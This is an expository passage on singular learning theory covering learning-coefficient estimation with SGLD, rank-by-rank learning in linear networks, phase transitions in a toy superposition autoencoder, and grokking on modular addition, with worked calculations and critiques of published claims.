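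SGLD doesn't satisfy either proviso. It takes finite steps with noisy gradients, and the pull makes the walk less likely to leave the neighbourhood but doesn't prevent it. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull doesn't change the answer under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but leave the proof to future work.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on about 550 random linear networks with between roughly a thousand and a hundred million weights. They drew the depths and widths at random and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices, so the product of a network's matrices often had some singular values equal to zero. They used each network to label its own dataset of 100,000 or a million inputs, so its weights were a perfect solution and Aoyagi's formula applied. The estimates followed the exact values closely over the whole range of sizes, and also when they trained a network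 by SGD and estimated the coefficient at the resulting weights.

The comparison is slightly inexact, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, whereas the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. Lau and colleagues don't expect the coefficient to differ much between a linear network's solutions, but say they aren't certain.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also reports the linear-network tests and adds one on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The exact coefficient isn't known for that network, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that computes gradients on the full dataset. The two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is evidence that small batches don't make the estimates less accurate, but both samplers could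 still be wrong in the same way. Furman and Lau say that checking the estimates for nonlinear networks will require new mathematics.

### What can go wrong

Nobody has proved that SGLD should work on these networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call its successful estimates "an open theoretical problem". They point out that existing guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution, and that linear networks with two or more layers exceed it. Earlier theorems show that the full-gradient version of the method diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly, because a step taken far from the solution can overshoot and land further out.

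Their benchmark compares five samplers on linear networks with up to about a hundred million weights. The researchers can generate solutions with different known coefficients within one network, which Lau and colleagues couldn't do. SGLD combined with RMSProp, a rule that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, reproduced the coefficients best.

Lau and colleagues say the step size matters most. If it is too small, the walk doesn't spread out in the time allowed and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the walk becomes unstable and the estimate comes out too high or overflows. They suggest monitoring how often a standard correction for numerical error would have accepted the steps, and aiming for 90 to 95%. They also warn that a loss that is still rising can mean a serious underestimate, so in their tests they discarded the first 90% of every walk.

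The pull can bias the answer too. Suppose the loss rises as $cw^2$ in some direction. With the pull included, that direction contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+\gamma/(2n\beta c)}$$

to the estimate, when it should contribute 1/2 for any positive $c$. Directions in which the curvature $c$ is far below $\gamma/(2n\beta)$ contribute almost nothing, just as if they were flat. The estimator thus has a finite resolution, which the exact coefficient doesn't have.

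The estimate can be negative away from a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates it for a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature. The random walk drifts downhill, so its average loss falls below the starting loss and the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2h^2\|g\|^2$, where $h=1/\sqrt\gamma$ is how far the pull lets the weights move. With $n\beta=1{,}000$, $h=0.01$ and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −1. This value reflects the slope and the choice of $h$, not degeneracy. Weights saved partway through training are often on such slopes.

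Imai's alternative uses the variance of the loss along the walk and needs no baseline $L_n(w^*)$. Cai shows that the same slope then gives a positive contribution of the same size. When each loss is computed on a small batch, the variance also includes noise from the choice of batch. Cai measures this noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracts it. In five training runs of a small digit classifier, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data). The corrected curve fell and then rose again in all five runs, while the uncorrected one kept falling from epoch 40 to 100. The correction doesn't remove errors in the random walk itself.

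Exact coefficients can be compared across architectures that can all represent the target, because a Bayesian learner's expected error is about $\lambda/n$ in each. Comparing estimates is riskier because the sampler needs smaller steps and longer walks for larger networks, so a difference between estimates may come from the sampler settings rather than the geometry. Lau and colleagues had no exact values to check against for ResNet18, an image classifier, and only compared versions of it that were trained differently, using the same sampler settings for each.

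### Learning one rank at a time

Training is also unusually easy to follow in linear networks. When the initial weights are small, the loss of a deep linear network tends to fall in steps separated by plateaus. On each plateau the network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Furman and Lau credit Jacot and colleagues (2021) with theoretical and experimental evidence that the product of the network's weight matrices has a higher rank at each successive saddle. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

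The mechanism is visible in a two-layer network with one unit per layer and a target $s$. Its loss is $\frac12(s-w_1w_2)^2$. If both weights start at the same small value $w$, gradient descent with small steps follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w\,(s-w^2).$$

While $w$ is small, it grows like $e^{st}$, so the loss barely changes for a time proportional to $1/s$ and then drops quickly. A larger network behaves roughly like a collection of such pairs, one for each singular value, and it learns the direction with the largest singular value first. With large initial weights, the directions don't have to grow from near zero, so the separate plateaus can disappear.

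Furman and Lau tracked the estimated coefficient during this process. Their networks had five inputs, five outputs and a target with singular values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The estimate rose whenever the loss dropped. Since weights near a saddle aren't at a minimum, they relabelled the data at each measurement with the network's current outputs, which made the current weights a perfect solution.

The rising staircase can't be the exact coefficient, because random initial weights practically never give a product of exactly rank 1 or 2. The weaker singular values are tiny but not zero, so the relabelled target has rank 5 throughout training and the formula gives $5\times(5+5-5)/2=12.5$ at every checkpoint. The estimates rose because the sampler couldn't detect the weak directions. Over its 100 steps with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the noise moves each weight by only about 0.01. The staircase is a good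 indicator of how many directions the network has learned, but it depends on the sampler's resolution as much as on the geometry.

### Does the posterior learn the ranks in the same order?

We can compare the two orders in the network with 6 inputs, 2 hidden units and 3 outputs. Its coefficient rises by 2 each time the rank rises by 1, so including another direction adds $2\log n$ to the free energy and subtracts $n$ times the loss that the direction removes. The added term is the same for every direction, so as $n$ grows, the posterior first concentrates on solutions with the direction that removes the most loss.

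If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, learning a direction with singular value $s$ reduces the loss by $s^2/2$, and gradient descent learns it at a rate proportional to $s$. Gradient descent and the posterior therefore both pick up directions in order from the largest singular value to the smallest. A direction with half the singular value takes gradient descent about twice as long to learn, but it takes roughly four times as much data before the posterior includes it.

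The orders can differ when the inputs have unequal variances. Suppose an input has variance $v$ and the target multiplies it by $g$. Learning this direction reduces the loss by $vg^2/2$, but gradient descent learns it at the rate $vg$.

| Direction | $v$ | $g$ | Learning rate $vg$ | Loss removed $vg^2/2$ | Examples at which the formula favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 650 |
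| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about 215 |

From small initial weights, gradient descent learns A first and takes roughly twice as long to learn B, but the posterior includes B first. The sample sizes are only rough estimates, because the formula describes minima and a rank-one solution is a saddle. No barrier separates the ranks, so the posterior shifts gradually here instead of jumping. Even so, the order in which it includes A and B depends only on how much each reduces the loss.

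Chen and colleagues conjecture that every sudden transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. The free energies of "nothing learned" and "only A learned" cross at about 650 examples, so the conjecture holds here if it requires only that crossing. But the posterior never concentrates on "only A learned", because "only B learned" always has lower free energy. Using the posterior to predict the first plateau after the initial one would therefore give the wrong solution, even though the network's coefficients are known exactly.

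### Exact zeros and power laws

In 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the singular limit is the wrong description of real networks, even if they learn like Bayesians. He accepts that for any fixed network the theorem holds beyond some number of examples. But he objects that this number may be out of reach, since in the worst case it grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

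He also objects that the theorem needs exact singularities, which generalises Skalse's worry about smoothed kinks. Researchers often analyse an idealised loss with an exactly flat valley, but the real loss differs slightly, for example because the network can only approximate the intended function. Almost any such difference curves the valley slightly, and the coefficient returns to that of an ordinary bowl, apart from the effect of symmetries built into the architecture.

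Vaintrob admits that worst-case arguments of this kind often don't matter in practice, so he gives two examples where he thinks the prediction fails. One is modular addition, which a later section discusses. The other is a two-layer linear network that learns to factorise a weight matrix taken from a real network. This problem matters in practice because engineers often approximate a large weight matrix, or a change to it, by a product of two thin ones, a technique called LoRA.

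He says the singular values of real weight matrices mostly follow a power law $s_i\approx i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5, so they shrink gradually and never reach zero. To apply the singular formula, one must choose a cut-off and treat the values below it as zero and those above it as clearly nonzero. That is legitimate if there is a wide gap at the cut-off, but with $\alpha=0.4$, neighbouring singular values around the fiftieth differ by less than 1%.

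Vaintrob leaves out the calculation, but Aoyagi's formula allows a rough version. Suppose the target is a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 100 nonzero singular values, $s_i=i^{-0.4}$, and the network has 100 hidden units. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and so is the noise on each output. Learning a direction requires estimating roughly 1,000 numbers, each with a variance of about $1/n$ because of the noise. Only singular values above roughly $\sqrt{1000/n}$ can therefore be distinguished from zero. The last column gives the coefficient for a target whose rank is the number of singular values above that threshold.

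| Examples $n$ | Singular values above $\sqrt{1000/n}$ | $\lambda$ at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 | 52,069 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 56,789 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 68,480 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 95,000 |

For any fixed cut-off, the formula predicts a constant coefficient, but the effective coefficient keeps rising with the number of examples, $n$. The cut-off that fits at 5,000 examples is badly wrong at 20,000. The coefficient for a zero target would be 48,750, and the excess over that baseline grows about as fast as $n^{1.25}$. This agrees with Vaintrob's claim that the singular prediction gets even the power law wrong.

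The coefficient does settle at 95,000 once $n$ is well above 40,000. By then all 100 singular values count as nonzero, and 95,000 is half the number of independent entries in a rank-100 matrix. Ordinary parameter counting gives the same value once it allows for the symmetry between the two factors, so the singular part of the theory isn't needed to obtain it.

The rough calculation is more favorable to the theory than Vaintrob's argument in two respects. First, the whole coefficient changes by less than a factor of two in the table, a smaller error than his claim that the prediction fails "already to first order" suggests. Second, reaching the limit doesn't require an exponential amount of data here. Ten times 40,000 examples, or two for each of the network's 200,000 weights, would probably be enough. His worst case may apply to other networks, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

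Vaintrob mentions two ways to defend the singular prediction. The important contribution might come from singular values that don't follow the power law, or matrix factorisation might be a poor model of how networks learn in general. He finds neither convincing, but he has shown only that the prediction fails for this kind of matrix and for modular addition.

He doesn't dismiss the estimator's measurements. He regards $\hat\lambda$ as a heat capacity, a thermodynamic quantity that measures how the average loss responds to temperature and is meaningful whether or not the loss has a singularity nearby. Furman and Lau's staircase fits this reading well. Their estimate followed the number of directions the network had learned, while the exact coefficient stayed at 12.5. The accuracy tests on linear networks don't address his objection, because Lau and colleagues built the low ranks into those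 networks as exact zeros.

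## A small autoencoder whose phase transitions were calculated before they were observed

A linear network's posterior moves gradually from one rank to the next. A predictable jump requires a model with separate solutions whose coefficients are known. Chen and colleagues found a nonlinear network small enough to meet both conditions. Murfet, who worked on it, said on the AXRP podcast in 2024 that his group had been sceptical about phase transitions a year earlier, because it wasn't clear that they occurred even in toy systems.

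### Six features in two dimensions

The network is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrower middle layer. In the main version, the input has six numbers, one per feature, and the middle layer has two. Each input is as sparse as possible, with one feature picked at random and given a strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and the other five set to zero.

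The network computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and six columns and $b$ contains six biases, so there are 18 parameters. Each column $W_i$ is an arrow in the plane that stands for feature $i$. When feature $i$ has strength $\mu$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)$. Output $i$ should be $\mu$ and the others should be zero.

Arrows at least 90° apart don't interfere with each other, but only four such arrows fit in the plane. With a fifth or sixth, neighbouring features trigger each other's outputs. Negative biases can suppress most of this interference, but they also weaken the output that should be on.

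Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the population loss, where its gradient is zero. In a $k$-gon, $k$ arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon and the remaining arrows have length zero. When a feature's arrow has length zero, its output is always zero if its bias is negative and a positive constant if its bias is positive. The best constant is 1/12, the feature's average value. Each plus sign in a polygon's name marks one such constant, so the $5^+$-gon reconstructs five features and outputs 1/12 for the sixth.

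For six features, the catalogue has 18 families of critical points. It is partly based on observation, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

### The loss and the coefficients in closed form

The population loss is easy to integrate because only one feature is active at a time. Suppose that feature $i$ is active, its arrow has the dot product $d>0$ with arrow $j$, and the bias $b_j$ lies between $-d$ and 0. Output $j$ then stays at zero until $\mu$ reaches $-b_j/d$ and rises in a straight line after that. Its average squared error is

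$$\int_{-b_j/d}^{1}(d\mu+b_j)^2\,d\mu=\frac{(d+b_j)^3}{3d}.$$

Every other combination of dot product and bias also gives an elementary integral. Adding the integrals gives an exact formula for the loss, with different expressions in different regions of parameter space.

Chen and colleagues looked for the polygons by giving all the arrows the same length and all the biases the same value. Setting the gradient to zero then gives two polynomial equations in two unknowns, which they solved numerically. The 6-gon has arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.618. For each active feature, the two neighbouring outputs contribute an error of 0.0062 each and the feature's own output contributes 0.0357, which adds up to a loss of 0.0482. The equations have no suitable solution when the number of features is between 9 and 203 and isn't a multiple of four.

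The second derivatives of the loss then give the learning coefficient $\lambda$. At these solutions, each independent direction in which the loss curves upwards adds 1/2 to it. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so at most 17 of the 18 directions in parameter space can affect the loss. At the 6-gon the loss curves upwards in all 17, so $\lambda=17/2$. At the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth arrow (two parameters) and its bias (one) have no effect, which leaves 14 directions and $\lambda=7$. Representing the sixth feature fixes those three parameters, which raises the coefficient by 3/2. The $5^+$-gon also fixes them, but with the arrow at zero and the bias at 1/12.

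| Solution | Directions in which the loss rises | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| $5^+$-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

These solutions are only mildly singular, since they have flat directions but no crossings. Anyone who knew which directions were flat could have found the coefficients by counting parameters, but the calculation is still a prediction because it came before the observations.

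### The predicted jump and the observed one

The 5-gon has the higher loss and the lower coefficient, so the posterior should prefer it at small $n$ and the 6-gon at large $n$. Without the constants, the free energies cross when

$$0.02055\,n=1.5\log n,$$

which gives $n\approx445$. The $5^+$-gon should never dominate. It has the same coefficient as the 6-gon and a higher loss, and by the time its loss advantage over the plain 5-gon counts for much, the 6-gon has overtaken both.

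To test this, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard Markov chain method, using ten random datasets at each sample size and six chains per dataset. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and by the number of positive biases. This sorting can misclassify samples, so they also grouped the samples by similarity and inspected members of each group.

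The main solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples, and the $5^+$-gon remained a small minority. With five features instead of six, the formula predicts a change from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. It also predicts that the $4^+$-gon never dominates, although its loss of 0.0567 is lower than the plain 4-gon's 0.0667. The samples matched both predictions.

Below about 400 examples the comparison isn't useful, because the posterior is so spread out that many samples don't resemble any known critical point. At 4,000 examples the sampler failed, because most chains started near the $5^+$-gon and rarely left it.

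The theory thus correctly predicted which solution replaces which, and roughly when. A closer prediction depends on the constants, which Chen and colleagues approximate using the prior density. Their prior is a standard normal distribution, which penalises large weights. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its penalty is 6.38, compared with 3.62 for the 5-gon. Including this difference moves the predicted crossing from 445 to 601, almost exactly where the samples changed over.

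The scale of the likelihood makes this agreement less impressive. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood with a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error and describe sampling from that likelihood, but they leave the factor out of the losses they put into the free energy formula. If the sampler used the likelihood as defined, the formula should use half the loss difference, which would roughly double both estimates.

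| Loss difference between 5-gon and 6-gon | Crossing without constants | Crossing with the prior penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02055 (no factor of 1/2) | 445 | 601 |
| 0.01028 (with the factor) | about 1,010 | about 1,320 |

The prior density is also only part of the constant. The 6-gon fixes three more parameters than the 5-gon, but the loss rises gently in these directions. In a Gaussian approximation with the factor of 1/2 included, this lowers the 6-gon's free energy by about 4. The 5-gon's spare arrow also has to stay short enough not to trigger the other outputs. Only a few per cent of the prior for the three spare parameters satisfies this, which raises the 5-gon's free energy by 3 or 4. Together, the two corrections lower the last estimate in the table from 1,320 to between 200 and 500.

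These corrections are rough, since a Gaussian approximation isn't very accurate in such shallow directions with a few hundred examples. But they are larger than the prior penalty and have the opposite effect. Reasonable versions of the calculation therefore give results from a few hundred examples to more than a thousand, and the close match at 601 is probably partly luck.

### What gradient descent did

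Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by SGD on 1,000 examples. In the first experiment, they used 30 random seeds and started each run near one of the 4-gons, with a little noise added to the weights. They chose this start so that training would pass through high-loss solutions, making transitions easier to see. Each run lasted 4,500 epochs in batches of 20, or 225,000 updates. Most runs had no transition. The paper plots a typical run with a transition and seven others that also had one. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at $n=100$ and trained for 5,000 epochs.

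In both experiments the loss settled on plateaus whose heights matched critical points in the catalogue. Chen and colleagues also used SGLD to estimate the LLC of the weights during training. Whenever the loss dropped to a new plateau, the estimate jumped upwards, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". It resembles the staircase in linear networks that learn one rank at a time, but here the plateaus correspond to solutions whose loss is known exactly.

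They list eight moves. Most involve unusual 4-gons in which some corners have such negative biases that their outputs never switch on. These solutions are easier to follow by counting how many of the six features each one reconstructs, how many it replaces with a constant, and how many it ignores. The losses below come from the closed formula, and the LLC estimates from separate, more careful sampling runs at each critical point.

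| Reconstructed / constant / ignored, before | After | Loss | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| 2 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 3 | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 1 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 4 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 2 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 2 | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 |
| 3 / 1 / 2 | 4 / 0 / 2 (4-gon) | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 |
| 3 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 1 ($4^+$-gon) | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 |
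| 4 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 1 (5-gon) | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.7 |
| 5 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 1 / 0 ($5^+$-gon) | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.7 → 9.9 |

In each of the first seven moves, SGD gave an arrow to a feature that had been getting a constant answer, never directly to one the network was ignoring. A likely reason is that an ignored feature's output is zero for every input, and a ReLU at zero passes no gradient back, so no example changes the feature's bias. A constant output is positive, so it keeps receiving gradients. The last move does switch an ignored output back on, which may be possible when the spare arrow is long enough to activate it.

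The table doesn't include the move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which the posterior samples had confirmed. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD make it. They allow that it may happen with a low probability per step, but the argument about gradients suggests that SGD can't start the move from a typical 5-gon, because the sixth feature is ignored and its arrow and bias stay where they are. The posterior can still shift to the 6-gon, since that shift doesn't depend on gradient steps.

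Where exact LLC values exist, the careful estimates are too high, at 7.7 for the 5-gon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the $5^+$-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon (exact value 8.5 for both). During training, Chen and colleagues couldn't know which solutions a run would visit, so they used one set of sampler settings throughout. With those settings, the estimate was negative at some of the most degenerate 4-gons because the sampler moved to a solution with lower loss. They consider the ordering of the estimates reliable even where the values are wrong.

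### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the "dynamical transitions $\alpha\to\beta$ encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents," meaning that Bayesian transitions underlie them. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

The hypothesis is weaker than it may seem, because a Bayesian transition here only requires that the free energies of the two solutions cross at some sample size. Neither solution has to dominate the posterior at that point. A transition in training lowers the loss, so if we ignore constants, the free energies cross exactly when the new solution has the higher learning coefficient. The hypothesis is therefore mostly the claim that training doesn't move to a solution that is both more accurate and more degenerate, and an example of such a move would be evidence against it.

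The evidence in the appendices is a set of free energy curves for the eight moves, with the prior penalty included. The curves cross in six cases. Chen and colleagues call the other two, in the first and third rows of the table, inconclusive. In those two cases the estimated LLC rises by only 0.2 and 0.07, while the estimates vary between sampling runs with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.

Even for the clearer moves, the number of examples at which the crossing occurs is uncertain. Chen and colleagues calculate that the move from the $4^+$-gon to the 5-gon occurs at about 380 examples, using a rise of 2 in the coefficient, which is roughly the difference between their estimates for the two solutions. With the exact value of 7 for the 5-gon, the rise is only 1.2 and the crossing moves to about 240 examples. Both figures lie in the range where Chen and colleagues warn that the formula may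 not describe the posterior.

The hypothesis could also constrain the order in which training reaches solutions. If training follows the same order as the posterior, each move should reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the move before it. Chen and colleagues find that their estimates fit this pattern, though the margin is smallest between the move to the $4^+$-gon and the move from there to the 5-gon. Without the constant terms, their estimates imply that the posterior would make these two moves at about 180 and 330 examples. With the exact coefficient for the 5-gon, the second figure also becomes about 180, which is too close to the first to determine the order of these two moves.

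Most of the uncertainty comes from the 4-gons. Their neighbouring arrows meet at exactly 90 degrees, which puts them on the boundary between regions where the loss has different formulas. The first derivatives agree across the boundary but the second derivatives don't, so the loss isn't analytic there. With four features, the 4-gon's coefficient is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on which side one approaches it from. With six features, the theoretical values are unknown. Seven of the eight moves start or end at a 4-gon, so the free energy formula isn't proven to apply to them, and they rely on estimated coefficients. Only the move from the 5-gon to the $5^+$-gon has exact coefficients at both ends.

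### Sample size is not training time

That move also shows how much the effect of increasing sample size can differ from the effect of training longer. Setting $0.00694\,n=1.5\log n$ for the 5-gon and the $5^+$-gon gives a crossing at about 1,590 examples, and the prior penalty barely changes it. By that sample size, the 6-gon has long held most of the posterior, but the crossing still counts as an antecedent under the hypothesis.

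But SGD went from a 5-gon to a $5^+$-gon with only 1,000 examples. At that sample size, the posterior samples contained more 5-gons than $5^+$-gons, so SGD moved to a solution with lower posterior probability, without seeing any new data. The $n$ in the free energy formula counts distinct examples, and it stayed at 1,000 throughout training, however often SGD reused them. For a fixed dataset the posterior doesn't change, so it has no sequence of transitions for training to follow.

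A researcher who knew the three exact coefficients and losses, and trained on 1,000 examples, would have wrongly expected the 6-gon on Bayesian grounds. The hypothesis wouldn't have corrected this, because it allows a move from the 5-gon to either the $5^+$-gon or the 6-gon and doesn't rank them. It limits which moves can happen during training, but doesn't predict which one will happen or at which step.

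*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tries to bring training time into the theory. It adapts Arrhenius's law from chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to temperature and the energy needed to start it. It proposes that the rate of a transition in training depends on the drop in free energy between the two solutions, scaled by an effective temperature that varies with settings such as the learning rate and batch size. To test this on the toy model of superposition, the researchers trained 60 networks for 4,500 iterations and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the transition rates.

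A line of this kind describes finished runs. It could predict new ones only if the effective temperature carried over from runs where it is known. The analogy with chemistry has another problem, because in Arrhenius's law the rate depends on the height of the barrier, not on how much energy the reaction releases, and the barrier between two solutions can't be worked out from their free energies. SGD moved from the 5-gon to the $5^+$-gon but not to the 6-gon, although by Chen and colleagues' numbers, at 1,000 examples, the first move would raise the free energy by about 3 and the second would lower it by about 7.

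## Modular addition, where training moves from memorising to generalising

In the toy model of superposition, gradient descent switched from one solution to another on a fixed dataset, so a growing sample size can't explain the changes. The best-known change of this kind is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later learns to answer correctly on new inputs. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks.

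The usual task is addition modulo a prime $p$. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p=53$ there are 2,809 possible pairs, and the experimenter keeps some of them for testing. In a typical run from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a one-layer transformer trained on 1,404 of these pairs. Its training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 93, but its test accuracy didn't pass 90% until epoch 1,637.

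A network could fit the training pairs with something like a lookup table, but that would not help with other pairs. The networks that generalise use trigonometry. For a frequency $k$, they turn each number $a$ into the angle $2\pi ka/p$. Adding numbers then adds their angles, and because full turns don't change an angle, sums that differ by a multiple of $p$ get the same angle. The network can score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 for the correct answer at every frequency and usually lower for the others. Summing over several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote of this sort among their neurons.

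Modular addition looks like an ideal case for singular learning theory. The memorising and generalising solutions fit the training data almost equally well, so their learning coefficients should determine which one the network learns.

### Which solution, and when

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the LLC to rank the solutions that fit the data. They treat when the network moves from one solution to another as a separate question, which depends on the optimiser. They say explicitly that they aren't equating sample size with training time. On their account, grokking is the move from the memorising solution to the generalising solution, which has a lower LLC.

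Under this division, the optimiser accounts for the entire delay, because the posterior odds are the same at epoch 100 as at epoch 10,000. With about 1,120 training pairs, $\log n$ is about 7, so an LLC gap of only 10 would give the generalising solution posterior odds of around $e^{70}$, constants aside.

To compare the solutions, Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for a two-layer network that squares its hidden values:

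$$f(x)=V\,(W^\top x)^2.$$

The input $x$ has $2p$ entries, all zero except a one marking $a$ and another marking $b$. Each of the $K$ hidden neurons adds its weight for $a$ to its weight for $b$, squares the sum and sends the result to the $p$ outputs. A neuron therefore has $2p$ incoming weights and $p$ outgoing ones.

For the memorising solution they assume that the hidden features are frozen. The incoming weights stay at their random starting values while the outgoing weights fit the data. The loss is then an ordinary quadratic function of the $pK$ outgoing weights, and the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which it rises:

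$$\lambda=\tfrac12\,p\,\min(l,K),$$

where $l$ is the dimension of the space spanned by all the features that random neurons could produce. For widths above $2p-1$ and far below $p^2$, they bound this between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$.

The generalising solution uses all the weights. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and quartering its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, so each neuron has $3p-1$ independent directions that can affect the function. If the neurons have no special relation to one another, all of these directions do affect it, and the LLC is $K(3p-1)/2$.

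The main experiment has $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$.

| Solution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | $p(2p-1)/2$ | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | $pK/2$ | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic | $K(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |

The generalising solution gets about three times the highest value allowed for the memorising one, which is the reverse of the claimed order.

### Can a smaller effective width restore the order?

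Two remarks in the paper could resolve this problem. First, the generic formula assumes that all $K$ neurons do different things. If the trained network can be written with only $K_{\text{eff}}$ distinct neurons, Cullen and colleagues replace $K$ with $K_{\text{eff}}$, and the result is below 27,136 when $K_{\text{eff}}$ is at most 343, about a third of the network's neurons. Second, they warn that trained networks may break the formula's assumptions and have a lower LLC than it gives. The appendices don't report a measurement of $K_{\text{eff}}$, so we don't know whether the trained networks have that few distinct neurons.

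The comparison with 27,136 is the relevant one, because the memorising formula gives exactly that value here. For any weights $s_a$ and $t_b$,

$$(s_a+t_b)^2-(s_a-t_b)^2=4s_at_b,$$

and sums of such products can produce any function of $a$ and $b$. So $l=p^2=2{,}809$, which is larger than $K$, and $\lambda=pK/2$.

An effective width below 343 is possible. The correct output for $p=53$ is a sum of 26 cosines, one for each frequency. By the identity above, eight squaring neurons can produce each cosine exactly, so 208 neurons are enough.

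But substituting $K_{\text{eff}}$ for $K$ leaves the other neurons out of the count, and they aren't free. Suppose a spare neuron is inactive because its outgoing weights are all zero. Its incoming weights can vary, but its $p$ outgoing weights have to stay at zero, which adds about $p/2$ to the LLC. (Setting the incoming weights to zero instead costs nearly the same.) If none of these conditions overlap, the total is

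$$\tfrac12K_{\text{eff}}(3p-1)+\tfrac12(K-K_{\text{eff}})\,p=\tfrac12pK+\tfrac12K_{\text{eff}}(2p-1).$$

The first term on the right is the memorising solution's LLC. By this count, the generalising solution has the higher LLC at every effective width.

Freezing the features also makes the memorising solution's coefficient artificially low, since the incoming weights can move in the real network. Letting them move can raise the number of independent directions to at most 59,519, because the training loss depends only on the network's 53 outputs on each of the 1,123 training pairs. The coefficient can therefore be at most half that, or about 29,760. A typical memorising solution should come close to this ceiling, which also applies to a generalising solution with many spare neurons.

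| How the directions are counted | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| The generic formulas | 27,136 | 80,896 |
| 208 active neurons, spare ones ignored | 27,136 | 16,432 |
| 208 active neurons, spare ones included | 27,136 | 38,056 |
| Training pairs only, all weights free | about 29,760 | at most about 29,760 |

If all weights are free, this rough count puts the generalising solution clearly below the ceiling only when its effective width is under about 50, and even then the gap is less than 10%. The generic value of 80,896 is impossible because it exceeds the ceiling even for the full set of 2,809 pairs, which is about 74,400. The derivation of the generic value assumes that any change in a neuron's quadratic function changes the loss, but inputs with exactly two ones test only part of that function.

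These counts don't prove that the memorising solution has the lower LLC, because a trained network may be degenerate in ways they miss. But the formulas also don't show that it has the higher LLC, as the account requires, so the evidence for that has to come from the measurements.

### What the estimates did during training

Cullen and colleagues trained the 1,024-neuron network from 100 random seeds on 40% of the pairs, with a small weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). They used SGLD to estimate the LLC throughout training, using only training data. The estimate rose to a peak while the network was memorising, then fell as validation accuracy climbed, although training accuracy hardly changed. They found the same rise and fall with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

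They take this as a sign that the network moved to a simpler region of low loss. The peak came before the jump in accuracy, so it might give early warning of generalisation. They don't test whether it predicts generalisation, though, and anyone watching a run would recognise the peak only after the estimate had started to fall.

To test whether the LLC estimate provides more information than the curvature of the loss, Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The two measures rose and fell together until the end of the grokking phase. After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC estimate kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still removing unneeded directions and sharpening those that remained. This could lower the number of directions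 while raising the sum of their curvatures.

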